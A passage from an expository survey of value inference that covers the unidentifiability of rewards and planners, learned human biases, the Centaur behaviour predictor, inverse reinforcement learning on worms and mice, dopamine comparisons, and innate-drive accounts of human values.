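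Researchers could get closer to a proper test by paying people to pursue an assigned goal, then checking whether the observer recovers it. Success would show that the model captures the mistakes people make in that task, but they might make different mistakes when they decide whether to smoke, where to live or how to treat strangers.

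## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Each model in the last section starts from a list of mistakes that people might make, such as giving in to temptation or misjudging the odds. An observer without such a list needs other assumptions to infer a person's mistakes and values together, however long the record of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

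### Three readings of a refused dessert

A dinner guest turns down a slice of cake. Perhaps the guest doesn't want cake, or perhaps they want it and are too shy to accept. To compare such explanations, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair. The reward function R contains what the person wants. The *planner* p is the decision procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, errors included. A pair fits the person's behaviour if

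p(R) = π

The observer already knows the whole policy π, meaning what the guest would do in every possible situation, so more data about the guest's behaviour can't help.

Any reward function R fits an observed policy π if it is paired with a planner that ignores R and always returns π. For example, a reward function that values cake above everything else fits a guest who never eats cake, as long as we assume the guest plans badly enough.

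This ambiguity is worse than the one in "Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour". The observer there knew the planner, and the reward functions that fit the behaviour at least agreed on which policies were best for the person in the environment the observer had watched. When the observer doesn't know the planner, the reward functions that fit needn't agree on anything.

Armstrong and Mindermann single out three pairs that fit any policy, and call them degenerate.

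| Planner | Reward function | What the guest wants | How a machine would please the guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the guest does, 0 for anything else | To refuse the cake | Don't serve cake |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the guest does, 0 for anything else | To eat the cake | Serve cake |
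| Indifferent: follows a fixed script | 0 for everything | Nothing | It makes no difference |

The same three readings fit everything else the guest does. Like the commuter's boarding reward, the perfect planner's reward function just restates the policy. Few people would take the perverse or the indifferent guest seriously, but an algorithm must be given a reason to reject them.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

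We usually reject far-fetched explanations using Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann make simplicity precise with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A million rolls of a die almost certainly have high complexity because the program has to contain the list of results.

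Their argument that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute the policy from it by applying p to R. That takes only a few extra instructions, so no pair that fits is much simpler than the policy.
2. Anyone who has the policy can construct each degenerate pair with a few more instructions.
3. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

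Suppose the shortest program for the guest's behaviour is a million bits long, and each conversion takes 100 bits. Then every pair that fits the behaviour needs at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,100.

The lengths depend on the programming language, and in a contrived language the correct pair could be the single character "0". The argument applies to languages in which operations such as "find the largest number" and "change the sign" are short.

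However, an explanation that is nearly the simplest can still be far less probable than the simplest one. Under a common version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a gap of 200 bits is decisive. The argument therefore also depends on the correct pair being more complex than the degenerate ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to expect this, though they call it a conjecture. They define the correct pair as one that agrees with human judgements about what is rational. Such a pair would have to specify how strong every bias is in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about rationality also differ between cultures, between people and even within one person. In a study by Slovic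 and Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. A pair that settles all these questions contains a lot of information that isn't in the policy.

This doesn't prove the conjecture, because a pair can contain a lot of information and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. A table of the planets' positions over a thousand years is long, but a short program containing the law of gravity and the starting positions can generate it. If behaviour results from a set of wants and a method of pursuing them, the correct pair might be the shortest program for the guest's behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to include that program. But if the brain doesn't divide neatly into these two parts, the shortest program may contain nothing that looks like a list of wants.

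A separate part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any pair (p, R) that fits, including the correct one, we can build another by reversing the sign of every reward and using a planner that treats each reward function as its opposite. The two reversals cancel out, so the new pair predicts the same behaviour. It is also about as complex as the original, but it attributes exactly the opposite wants to the guest.

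The original is not shorter than the version with two minus signs, because "choose the action with the lowest number" is as short as "choose the action with the highest". Programmers use the first rule when the numbers stand for costs and the second when they stand for rewards. Whether the numbers represent wants or aversions depends only on the observer's interpretation.

Other measures of simplicity don't avoid the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it remains if the measure also counts a program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as a guest who is indifferent in half of all situations and perfect in the other half.

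### What a wrong reading could cost

The damage depends on *regret*, the reward lost by following one policy instead of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann call the potential regret near-maximal in their introduction, but the theorem they use, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, guarantees only that for any policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. The observer can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the guest's behaviour.

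If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the machine only decides whether to serve a guest cake, the worst mistake reduces the reward by 2. Tossing a coin would lose 1 on average if the guest has a strong preference either way, and no other policy has a better worst case. If the machine adopted the reversed reward function, it would pursue whatever the guest likes least.

These are worst cases, and they don't show how often a practical algorithm would go so wrong. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes the difficulty in less extreme terms in his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He supposes that we have unlimited computing power and a table of what someone would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use these to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano considers it wide open.

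Christiano grants that IRL works in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. This fits IRL's success in Google Maps. Such a simple model probably isn't adequate for designing a city or running a company, where people want a machine to do better than human experts. In these domains, the error model determines which parts of human behaviour the machine should copy and which it should correct. He doubts that such a model is any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour.

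He also thinks progress in cognitive science might show that the question isn't well defined. The most principled answer to what the brain optimises may be reproductive success, which isn't what anyone is looking for.

### Assumptions that would decide between the readings

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. An observer needs *normative assumptions*, which specify what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake. No observation can supply them, but a few simple ones might be enough for data to do the rest. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried the first three in this table:

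| Assumption | What it helps to exclude | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| People come close to getting what they want | The perverse guest | Addiction, or tasks that people are bad at |
| People plan in the same way in similar situations | A separate excuse for every meal | People may have different biases in different tasks |
| The observer knows what the person wants in some tasks | The indifferent guest, if behaviour changes with the goal | Mistakes in those tasks may not occur in others |
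| Biases were a good use of limited thinking in our ancestors' environment | Biases with no such explanation | It treats reproductive success as the person's goal |
| People's statements about what they want are mostly true | Readings that contradict those statements | Politeness and self-deception |

The first assumption, near-rationality, excludes only the perverse guest. The perfect guest counts as fully rational because they always get the highest possible reward, and the indifferent guest does too because every outcome is worth zero. To exclude the other two, an observer also has to restrict the planner or the reward function, for example by requiring a planner that would work well for many different goals.

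#### Speech and regret

An observer could also ask the guest. If the guest says on the way home that they wish they had eaten the cake, this seems to show that refusing was a mistake. Likewise, the smoker who regrets every cigarette seems to tell us which part of their behaviour to discount.

But speaking is behaviour too, and a complete policy includes everything a person would say. If the guest is a perfect planner, they wanted to refuse the cake and then wanted to complain about it. To rule this out, the observer has to assume that people usually mean it when they say what they want. This assumption is plausible and much easier to defend than a full list of human biases, but it is still normative.

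People's statements about what they want can also be unreliable. The guest might say "I'm full" only to be polite. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of survey questions can change how people assess their own values, and that people have trouble seeing their own biases. An observer who relies on speech therefore needs a second error model, for what people say.

How a person arrives at a decision is a different kind of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the last two tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. If she wants to win money, she has probably worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. If she is in love with Bob and wants him to win, she has probably judged from his confidence that he will win. Her action is the same in both cases, but the calculations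 behind it differ.

If Alice were a computer program with labelled variables, a programmer could find the answer in the code. For a human, the evidence would have to come from the brain, which the next section discusses. Because the brain has no labels, an observer would still have to work out what each part of its calculation stands for.

### How people read one another

People infer what others want all the time, and their inferences often agree. Most hosts would conclude that the guest is full, on a diet or shy, and none would think of the perverse reading. Because their theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that weren't learned from observation.

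Cognitive scientists have tried to find out what those assumptions are. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people understand an action by assuming that the other person plans more or less rationally, then working backwards to the goal. This theory, called *inverse planning*, is essentially Bayesian IRL used as a model of the human observer. Their best-known paper on it appeared in 2009, and an earlier one, *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (2007), reports two experiments in which participants judged the goals of a moving figure.

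The researchers compared the participants' judgements with three models of an observer. A model in which the figure has one fixed goal predicted the judgements poorly. A model with more complex goals, which can include subgoals, did fairly well in one experiment and worse in the other. A model in which the goal can change matched the judgements best in both. When a figure leaves the best route to its apparent goal, people tend to infer that its goal has changed, not that it made an unlikely error.

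A designer could give a machine the same assumptions, and it would then interpret everyday behaviour much as people do. This would rule out all three degenerate readings of the guest at once, but it is hard to do. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging whether someone made a mistake to social skills, which people find easy to use but very hard to write down as a program.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the judgements are right. A figure in an experiment has no real wants, so observers can't be wrong about them. With real people, the tendency to infer a change of goal could hide the mistakes that matter. Observers with that tendency would conclude that Alice, who set out for the vegetarian cafe in the last section and ended up eating donuts, had changed her mind. Yet the judges who had reason to think she preferred the cafe attributed her choice to temptation. So people's shared assumptions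 don't amount to a single rule, and what they infer depends on what else they know.

Cultural differences also make it harder to separate values from mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently. A machine with one group's assumptions would infer that group's values from everybody's behaviour.

### Learning biases from data

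Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn a person's planner instead of having a designer specify it. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function, returns a policy, and can imitate many kinds of planning. If researchers know the rewards, they can train the planner until it predicts the person's behaviour, and if they know the planner, they can adjust the rewards instead.

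The simulated people moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Six of the twelve types of people made no random errors. Of these, one was optimal, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where a step would lead, one was underconfident, and two discounted hyperbolically, one naively and one with foresight. The other six were the same types with Boltzmann noise added. Each method learned from 8,000 demonstrations.

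The team tried two ways of learning the planner, both of which assume that a person plans in the same way on every grid:

- *With known goals.* The network learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000.
- *Without known goals.* The network first learned to imitate an optimal planner in simulation, which builds in the assumption that people are close to optimal. It then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

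The score was the reward a machine earns by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a share of the most it could have earned. Averaged over all twelve types, learning the biases scored 89.5 per cent with known goals and 86.4 per cent without them. Replacing the learned biases with a fixed assumption lowered the same network's score to 79.7 per cent if the assumption was that everyone is Boltzmann-rational, and to 67 per cent if it was that everyone is optimal.

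Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the network's imprecise planning causes a loss larger than this gain. When they replaced the network with an exact planning algorithm, the score for the optimal person rose to 98.1 per cent, against 86 to 89 per cent for the learned planners. The exact algorithm also beat both learning methods for every biased person who made no random errors, though it had no model of their biases. But when Boltzmann noise added random errors to the optimal person's choices, it scored only 8.7 per cent, and its average over all twelve types of person was 71.9 per cent, well below the learned planners. The conclusion therefore holds for the systematic biases in this test, but not for random errors.

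The results for the optimal person also show that accurate prediction is weak evidence about values. The last column of this table shows the share of the person's actions that each method predicted correctly on new grids with the walls in different places.

| Method | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning algorithm | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Planner learned with known goals | 86.9% | 62.0% |
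| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from an optimal planner | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method in the last row made no normative assumption about how good people are at getting what they want. It predicted behaviour best but was nearly useless for finding out what the person wanted. The exact algorithm's low accuracy is partly an artefact, since several actions are often equally good and a method can predict one the person didn't choose. But we would expect the last method's contrasting results from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because a planner and a reward function can together fit behaviour well even when both are wrong.

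The researchers simulated all of these people and programmed their errors. Shah and colleagues also point out that real people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would undermine the assumption that both methods share.

### Predicting choices without naming values

Predicting human behaviour has become much easier since 2019. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B further trained on the results of psychological experiments. The data set, Psych-101, describes 160 experiments in plain English, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur learns to predict a participant's next choice from what they have seen and done so far.

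The team kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the choices people made. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and psychologists' models of the individual tasks 0.56. These scores mean the models typically gave probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 per cent to the choice a person made. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where the team had such a model to compare.

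Centaur also did well on experiments that weren't in its training data. When the story in a familiar task was changed from spaceships to magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61. The training data had included gambling tasks with two options and with more than three. On one with exactly three, Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model 0.98.

Critics dispute how to interpret these scores. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best, but removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and on two of them even when given only the list of earlier choices. Its predictions were worse than with the full text, so the text matters, but the researchers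 conclude that Centaur relies heavily on statistical cues, such as whether people tend to repeat their last answer. They add that this doesn't invalidate the general approach. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

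These criticisms matter less for inferring values than they may seem to. Suppose a later version of Centaur understood every instruction and predicted every choice perfectly. An observer would then have the complete policy π, which Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already assumes. All the pairs that fit π make the same predictions, so better prediction can't favour one over another. A machine that acted on the predictions alone would do what the person would have done, including the mistakes. Christiano argued ten years earlier that even a perfectly accurate model of people can take a machine only as far as imitating them.

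A good predictor could still be useful when combined with a normative assumption. For example, an observer who trusts what people say after a week's reflection could use a predictor to estimate someone's answer without making them wait a week. But the observer has to choose which predicted answers to trust.

Making a predictor easier to interpret doesn't settle whether a pattern in behaviour reflects a value or a mistake. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a simple model of how people choose between two products, each rated by four experts of varying reliability. The resulting model predicted choices as well as Centaur did. In the model, people combine two rules of thumb, counting the positive ratings and following the most reliable expert. People might count ratings as a shortcut they would drop if they had more time, or because they prefer products that most experts like. A machine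 that shops for them would need to distinguish these explanations, but the model is consistent with both.

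## Estimating reward functions from animal behaviour and brain recordings

Neuroscientists use IRL to infer a reward function from an animal's behaviour, and treat that function as a measurement of what the animal wants. In the laboratory, they can check the measurement in ways that nobody can for human values. They can make an animal hungry or thirsty and see whether the inferred reward changes as it should. They also know where they put the water, and they can disable particular neurons or record from the brain while the animal acts.

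### Worms on a temperature gradient

The roundworm *C. elegans* remembers the temperature at which it grew up. On a plate that is warmer at one end, a worm raised at 20°C with plenty of food moves toward that temperature, while a worm that had no food at 20°C avoids it. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (Yamaguchi, Naoki et al., 2018) tested whether IRL would detect this reversal.

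They tracked groups of 80 to 150 worms for an hour on plates running from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C and 20 to 26°C. A worm can't know where it is on the plate, so the researchers described its state by the temperature and how fast the temperature was changing. Their behavioural model assumes that a worm tends to keep going in the same direction, and that departing from this drift takes effort. The best policy is then

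π(s′ | s) ∝ P(s′ | s) · exp(v(s′))

where P is the probability that drifting alone leads to state s′, and v is the value of that state. If a worm would drift to either of two states with equal probability, and one has a value 1 higher, the worm ends up there 73 per cent of the time. The researchers searched for the values that made the recorded movements most probable, with a penalty for abrupt jumps between neighbouring states. The rewards follow from the values:

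r(s) = v(s) − log Σ P(s′ | s) · exp(v(s′))

For well-fed worms, the value was highest at a steady 20°C. These worms favoured rising temperatures when below 20°C and falling temperatures when above it. They also tended to move along lines of constant temperature. For starved worms, the value was lower at 20°C than at the temperatures around it, and it no longer depended on the rate of temperature change.

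Yamaguchi and colleagues checked the result for the well-fed worms in four ways:

- A model with both temperature and its rate of change predicted movements that it hadn't seen better than a model with temperature alone (p = 0.0002).
- Simulated worms that followed the inferred values gathered near 20°C.
- Both patterns, heading for 20°C and following lines of constant temperature, were stronger than in 1,000 shuffled versions of the records (p < 0.001).
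- A strain without the ASI neurons, which seem to play no part in this behaviour, gave the same two patterns.

These are good checks that the method finds a real regularity. Yamaguchi and colleagues also write that it identifies which states are pleasant and unpleasant for a worm, a claim that is harder to justify. In another strain, they removed the AFD neurons, which sense changes in temperature. Those worms moved towards the cold, and the inferred value rose steadily as the temperature fell. The worms may have come to like the cold, or they may have lost the ability to steer towards the temperature they still preferred. The method assumes every worm pursues its rewards optimally, so damage to a worm's steering shows up as a change in its inferred rewards. Here the experimenters can at least suspect damaged steering, because they know which neurons they removed.

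### Mice whose goals change

A mouse that has just had a drink soon wants something else, although a worm's preference may last an hour. But earlier IRL studies of pigeons, seabirds, rats and worms all assumed that one fixed reward function explained everything the animal did, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

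*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) dropped this assumption. It used Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues' recordings of mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and dead ends. Ten thirsty mice could get water at one of the dead ends. Ten others weren't thirsty, and their labyrinth had no water. Each group could move freely between its home cage and the labyrinth for seven hours.

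In their model, the reward for being at place s at time t is

r_t(s) = α₁(t) · u₁(s) + α₂(t) · u₂(s) + …

Each u is a "goal map" that gives every place in the labyrinth a fixed reward. The weights α set how much each map counts at a given moment, and the model assumes they change slowly. The algorithm alternates between improving the maps with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the maps fixed. The mice's choices follow the maximum causal entropy model.

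The thirsty mice had one map that rewarded the water port and another that rewarded home. The water map had more weight at the start of a trip, and the home map had more weight after about six seconds. The other mice also had a home map, but their second map, which Ashwood and colleagues named "explore", spread reward over much of the labyrinth. For these mice, the dead end where the thirsty mice found water was no more rewarding than an average place. In both groups, the model predicted new trips much better than methods with a fixed reward function.

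This comes close to the ideal test, in which experimenters change what an animal wants and see whether the estimated reward function changes to match. But the groups differed in both thirst and the presence of a water port, so we can't tell how much of the difference in their results was due to thirst. Adding a group of thirsty mice in a labyrinth without water would help. The researchers also selected trips that resembled one another, which excluded roughly the first 25 trips by each mouse, so the estimated reward functions describe a settled routine.

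#### Switching between goals

Ke and colleagues analysed the thirsty mice without selecting similar trips. They used 238 stretches of 500 steps, whereas earlier analyses used stretches of about 20. Their model, SWIRL, assumes that a mouse is in one of several hidden modes, each with its own reward function. The chance of switching modes depends on where the mouse is, and the reward can depend on where the mouse was one step earlier. The algorithm starts with a guess at the reward functions and works out how probable each mode is at each moment. It then uses those probabilities to refit the reward functions and the switching probabilities, and repeats.

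The best fit had three modes, which Ke and colleagues named water, home and explore, although the algorithm received no information about where the water or the home cage was. The inferred rewards also reflected the fact that staying at the port after a drink was pointless, because the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds. In explore mode, on a scale from 0 to 1, the inferred reward was 0.7 for arriving at the port from elsewhere, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving.

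This is stronger evidence than a good prediction score. The experimenters made the 90-second rule, so they know what a mouse that understands it should do, and the inferred rewards fit that behaviour. Within an hour, the mice were taking the shortest route from the entrance to the water, which gives some independent support to the assumption that they were good at getting what they wanted. In a simulated grid with a similar rule about water, where the true rewards were known, only the full version of SWIRL recovered them accurately.

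Still, the number of goals found depends partly on the model. Ashwood and colleagues found two for the thirsty mice and Ke and colleagues found three, though from different selections of the same recordings. Versions of SWIRL with a longer memory predicted new data even better. The more a reward function can vary with the moment, the mode and the past, the more behaviour it can fit. In the extreme, it would reward whatever the mouse does next, just as the dinner guest's reward function rewarded refusing the cake.

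#### Goals that change and goals that only seem to

A reward function can have a fixed rule that water is worth more to a thirsty mouse, as long as the mouse's state includes thirst. If the model leaves thirst out, the reward for water seems to rise and fall. A machine that reused the reward function to look after the mouse would need the fixed rule, because it couldn't use the weights from one night in the labyrinth to decide when to offer water the next day.

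*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) lets switches between intentions depend on accumulated experience, such as growing tiredness or satiation. SWIRL can represent the past only by treating each sequence of recent places as a separate state, so covering two places in the labyrinth takes 127² = 16,129 states. The new model avoids this increase in states. Its controlled test uses a simulated grid in which a hidden counter tracks frustration.

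Rewards are harder to infer from smooth movement than from movement through a labyrinth with a limited number of places. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) models freely moving mice, but its method for calculating rewards from the results works only with discrete states and actions, so the paper tests inferred rewards only in that simpler setting.

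### Comparing inferred rewards with dopamine

Brain recordings offer another check on an inferred reward function. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer, describe the link between reinforcement learning and the brain's reward circuits as one of the most celebrated successes of computational neuroscience. Neurons that release dopamine fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse. In the simplest account, they signal a *reward prediction error*:

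δ = R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value expected beforehand.

Jeffrey Markowitz and colleagues recorded dopamine in part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, while mice wandered around an empty arena. Software divided the mice's behaviour into short units such as sniffing, grooming and running. A simulated learner given the recorded dopamine as its reward reproduced the mice's transitions from one unit to the next. IRL might therefore be able to infer something like the dopamine signal from the transitions.

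Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to 159 recordings and found five modes. They compared each mode's reward function with the average dopamine level during that mode.

| Mode | What the inferred rewards favour | Correlation with dopamine | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pausing in some situations, with other activity still possible | 0.40 | 16% |
| 2 | Staying active | 0.04 | Under 1% |
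| 3 | Pausing | 0.18 | 3% |
| 4 | Sniffing | 0.48 | 23% |
| 5 | Pausing | 0.27 | 7% |

(The last column is the square of the correlation.) Modes 3 and 5 became more common towards the end of the recordings, which fits Markowitz's earlier finding that the mice slow down over time. SWIRL also predicted new behaviour better than a standard method that models the transitions directly, without rewards. This is modest evidence that it is useful to describe the mice's behaviour in terms of what they want.

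Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same experiment. Dopamine varies even when a mouse repeats the same transition, so they inferred a range of possible rewards for each transition instead of one number. The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine, so it accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in average dopamine. The spread of inferred rewards also resembled the spread of dopamine levels, but they had chosen a lopsided distribution because dopamine signals were known to be lopsided, so part of this resemblance was built in. They don't claim that their method recovers the one true reward function.

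The two comparisons are not independent, since they use the same recordings and share two authors. The correlations are also hard to interpret. If dopamine signals a prediction error, even the correct reward function wouldn't closely match the dopamine signal. A mouse that gets exactly the reward it expects has a prediction error of zero, however much it likes the reward. Low and moderate correlations are therefore both weak evidence about whether an inferred reward function is correct.

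### Inferring beliefs along with rewards

Animals can have false beliefs too, and inverse rational control is a version of IRL that allows for them. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an animal sees only part of its environment and acts rationally given its beliefs about the rest. According to Ashwood and colleagues, the method infers both how the animal's beliefs change and what it finds rewarding. Neuroscientists can then look for the inferred beliefs in neural activity.

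That second step would help with the two commuters whose ticket data are identical, one who overestimates how often the connection fails and one who minds changing trains as much as nine extra minutes. Suppose an observer could measure their prediction errors on the rare mornings when they take the route with a change:

| | Connection holds | Connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it fails every other day | +13.5 | −13.5 |
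| Knows the odds, but dislikes changing | +5.4 | −21.6 |

The dislike of changing doesn't affect these numbers because it is the same every time and the commuter already expects it. Success and failure surprise the mistaken commuter equally, but failure surprises the informed commuter four times as much as success does. An observer can compare the two reactions without knowing how many units of neural activity correspond to a minute, but has to assume that the brain signals good and bad surprises on the same scale.

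A recording could thus distinguish a false belief from a preference when behaviour alone could not. But the example assumes a clean prediction error signal, and Mineault and colleagues warn that reward circuits carry several kinds of signal, which depend on the animal's internal state and change over time.

### The roadmap for finding the brain's reward function

Mineault and colleagues evaluate a proposal to infer the brain's loss and reward functions and build suitable ones into AI. A *loss function* is a score that a system learns to keep low, so it works like a reward function with the sign reversed. They focus on loss functions because these define a goal without specifying the hardware, whereas a brain's structure and way of learning may depend heavily on what it is made of. This is a version of the argument for architecture independence. They consider three routes.

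**Task-driven networks.** Researchers train artificial neural networks on different goals and see which network's internal activity best predicts brain recordings. This has taught neuroscientists a lot about how brains represent what they see and hear, but it is poor at identifying a goal. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well. Scores on Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares vision models with brains, have stayed roughly flat for six years. Mineault and colleagues conclude that these methods can't yet identify the brain's loss functions. The problem resembles partial identifiability in IRL, with brain activity in place of behaviour.

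Most studies that combine IRL with brain recordings infer a reward function from behaviour alone, then compare it with brain activity, as Ke and colleagues and Wu and colleagues did. Mineault and colleagues suggest using the brain data in the inference itself. They expect this would reduce ambiguity about which reward function explains the behaviour, and rely less on assumptions about rationality. They also suggest inferring rewards from prediction errors, or tracing the neural connections into dopamine neurons.

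**Evolution.** Researchers could compare the brains and behaviour of many species to catalogue the drives they share, then either give those drives to artificial agents or simulate agents that have them. The next section discusses how such drives might relate to human values.

The main obstacle for the second route is that real reward functions are messier than those in textbooks. In a typical experiment, the researcher controls the reward, a drop of juice, but the animal learns from the reward its brain generates in response. This internal reward has many components, such as food, sleep, affection and social recognition. Many rewards shrink as the animal gets more of them, and what is rewarding changes over a lifetime. The mouse studies of 2025 and 2026 have made progress on rewards that change from moment to moment, but only in environments with at most a few hundred states. Mineault and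 colleagues list this limit on IRL as another bottleneck.

Data on rewards that the brain sets for itself are also scarce. The best example is birdsong. A young songbird memorises an older tutor's song, then practises on its own. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when a note comes out better than expected and pause when it comes out worse. Because the bird learns its standard from another bird, this reward is closer to a human cultural value than thirst is. Mineault and colleagues raise the possibility that people learn aesthetic preferences in a similar way.

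Brain imaging has found prediction errors in the human ventral striatum. But most of these experiments use simple gambling tasks designed to isolate one mechanism, and Mineault and colleagues consider them ill-suited to learning what people find rewarding in everyday life. Researchers have also applied IRL-like methods to humans, but for narrow questions. For example, Ashwood and colleagues mention a study that inferred what a person minimises when reaching for something.

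### What a reward signal could settle

If neuroscientists overcame these obstacles and could record a person's prediction errors perfectly, the recordings would resolve one of the ambiguities that behaviour leaves open. In the clock example, the person who values a working clock at 10 has a prediction error of +5 when the repair succeeds and −5 when it fails, while the person who values the tinkering at 5 has an error of zero in both cases.

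A machine that repairs clocks better than the person does would need to know which of the two it is working for. In general, prediction errors reveal redistribution but not potential shaping, because shaping also lowers the value of every state by its potential Φ, which cancels the change in reward in the formula for δ. The student who sits through lectures for the sake of a degree would therefore have the same prediction errors as the one who enjoys the lectures. That may be tolerable, since shaping does no harm if the machine discounts the future as the person does. A bigger limitation is that recordings cover only outcomes that happen. If a train has never waited for one commuter while 300 other passengers sat in it, the recordings would contain nothing about that outcome.

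Recordings can also provide evidence against some of the stranger planners in the last section. Suppose the guest who always refuses cake gets a slice by mistake and their dopamine neurons fire in a burst. That would be hard to explain if the guest wanted nothing, or wanted only to refuse. A sceptic could still say that the burst signals disappointment. Neuroscientists reject that reading because the same neurons fire when a hungry animal unexpectedly gets food, and they assume that hungry animals want food. That assumption is about as safe as any, but it is normative and doesn't come from the recordings.

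Inferring what a person values from a reward signal is a much larger step. Mineault and colleagues note that food never quite stops being rewarding, since the body can store fat for later, and that some researchers blame this, together with today's very tempting foods, for the obesity epidemic. A perfect recording might therefore show a high reward for a third slice of cake that a person would rather not have wanted. It could show that the person ate the slice because of a craving and not by chance. But whether a machine should serve a fourth slice depends on how much the craving ought to count, and a more precise recording wouldn't settle that.

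Mineault and colleagues face the same question when they propose to screen human reward functions and leave out aggression and power-seeking. If those drives are part of the brain's reward function, the reason for removing them has to come from outside that function.

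## Innate drives as the source of human values

Someone who eats a third slice of cake may crave it and also wish they had stopped at two. Steven Byrnes thinks that both the craving and the wish come, directly or indirectly, from the reward function that evolution built into the brain. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), which announces a revision of his essay series, he makes the same claim about compassion and the sense of justice. If he is right, researchers would have another way to infer human values: find the innate drives first, then work out how a lifetime of learning turns them into wants.

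Innate drives are probably much simpler than the wants that grow out of them, because genes have to specify the drives. Most people also share them. But two children with much the same drives can grow up to have different values, one becoming a monk and the other a soldier, so inferring values from drives also requires an account of how people learn.

### A learner and its built-in rewards

In the 2024 essay *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem* includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts with random settings, much like an untrained neural network, and learns everything a person knows about the world. The *steering subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which supply the innate drives.

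The steering subsystem has its own crude senses. The superior colliculus, an area of the brainstem, detects simple shapes and movements, such as something small that skitters. A circuit like this can make a person jump at a spider before the cortex has identified it. It will also fire at centipedes and miss a venomous spider that sits still.

The neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone explains in the magazine Asterisk why evolution couldn't just reward survival and reproduction. By the time an animal could learn from those rewards, it would already be dead or have failed to mate. Evolution instead supplied rewards for things that tend to help, such as food, warmth, play and exploration. These rewards differ between species, which is why squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other, even though the learning parts of their brains have a similar structure.

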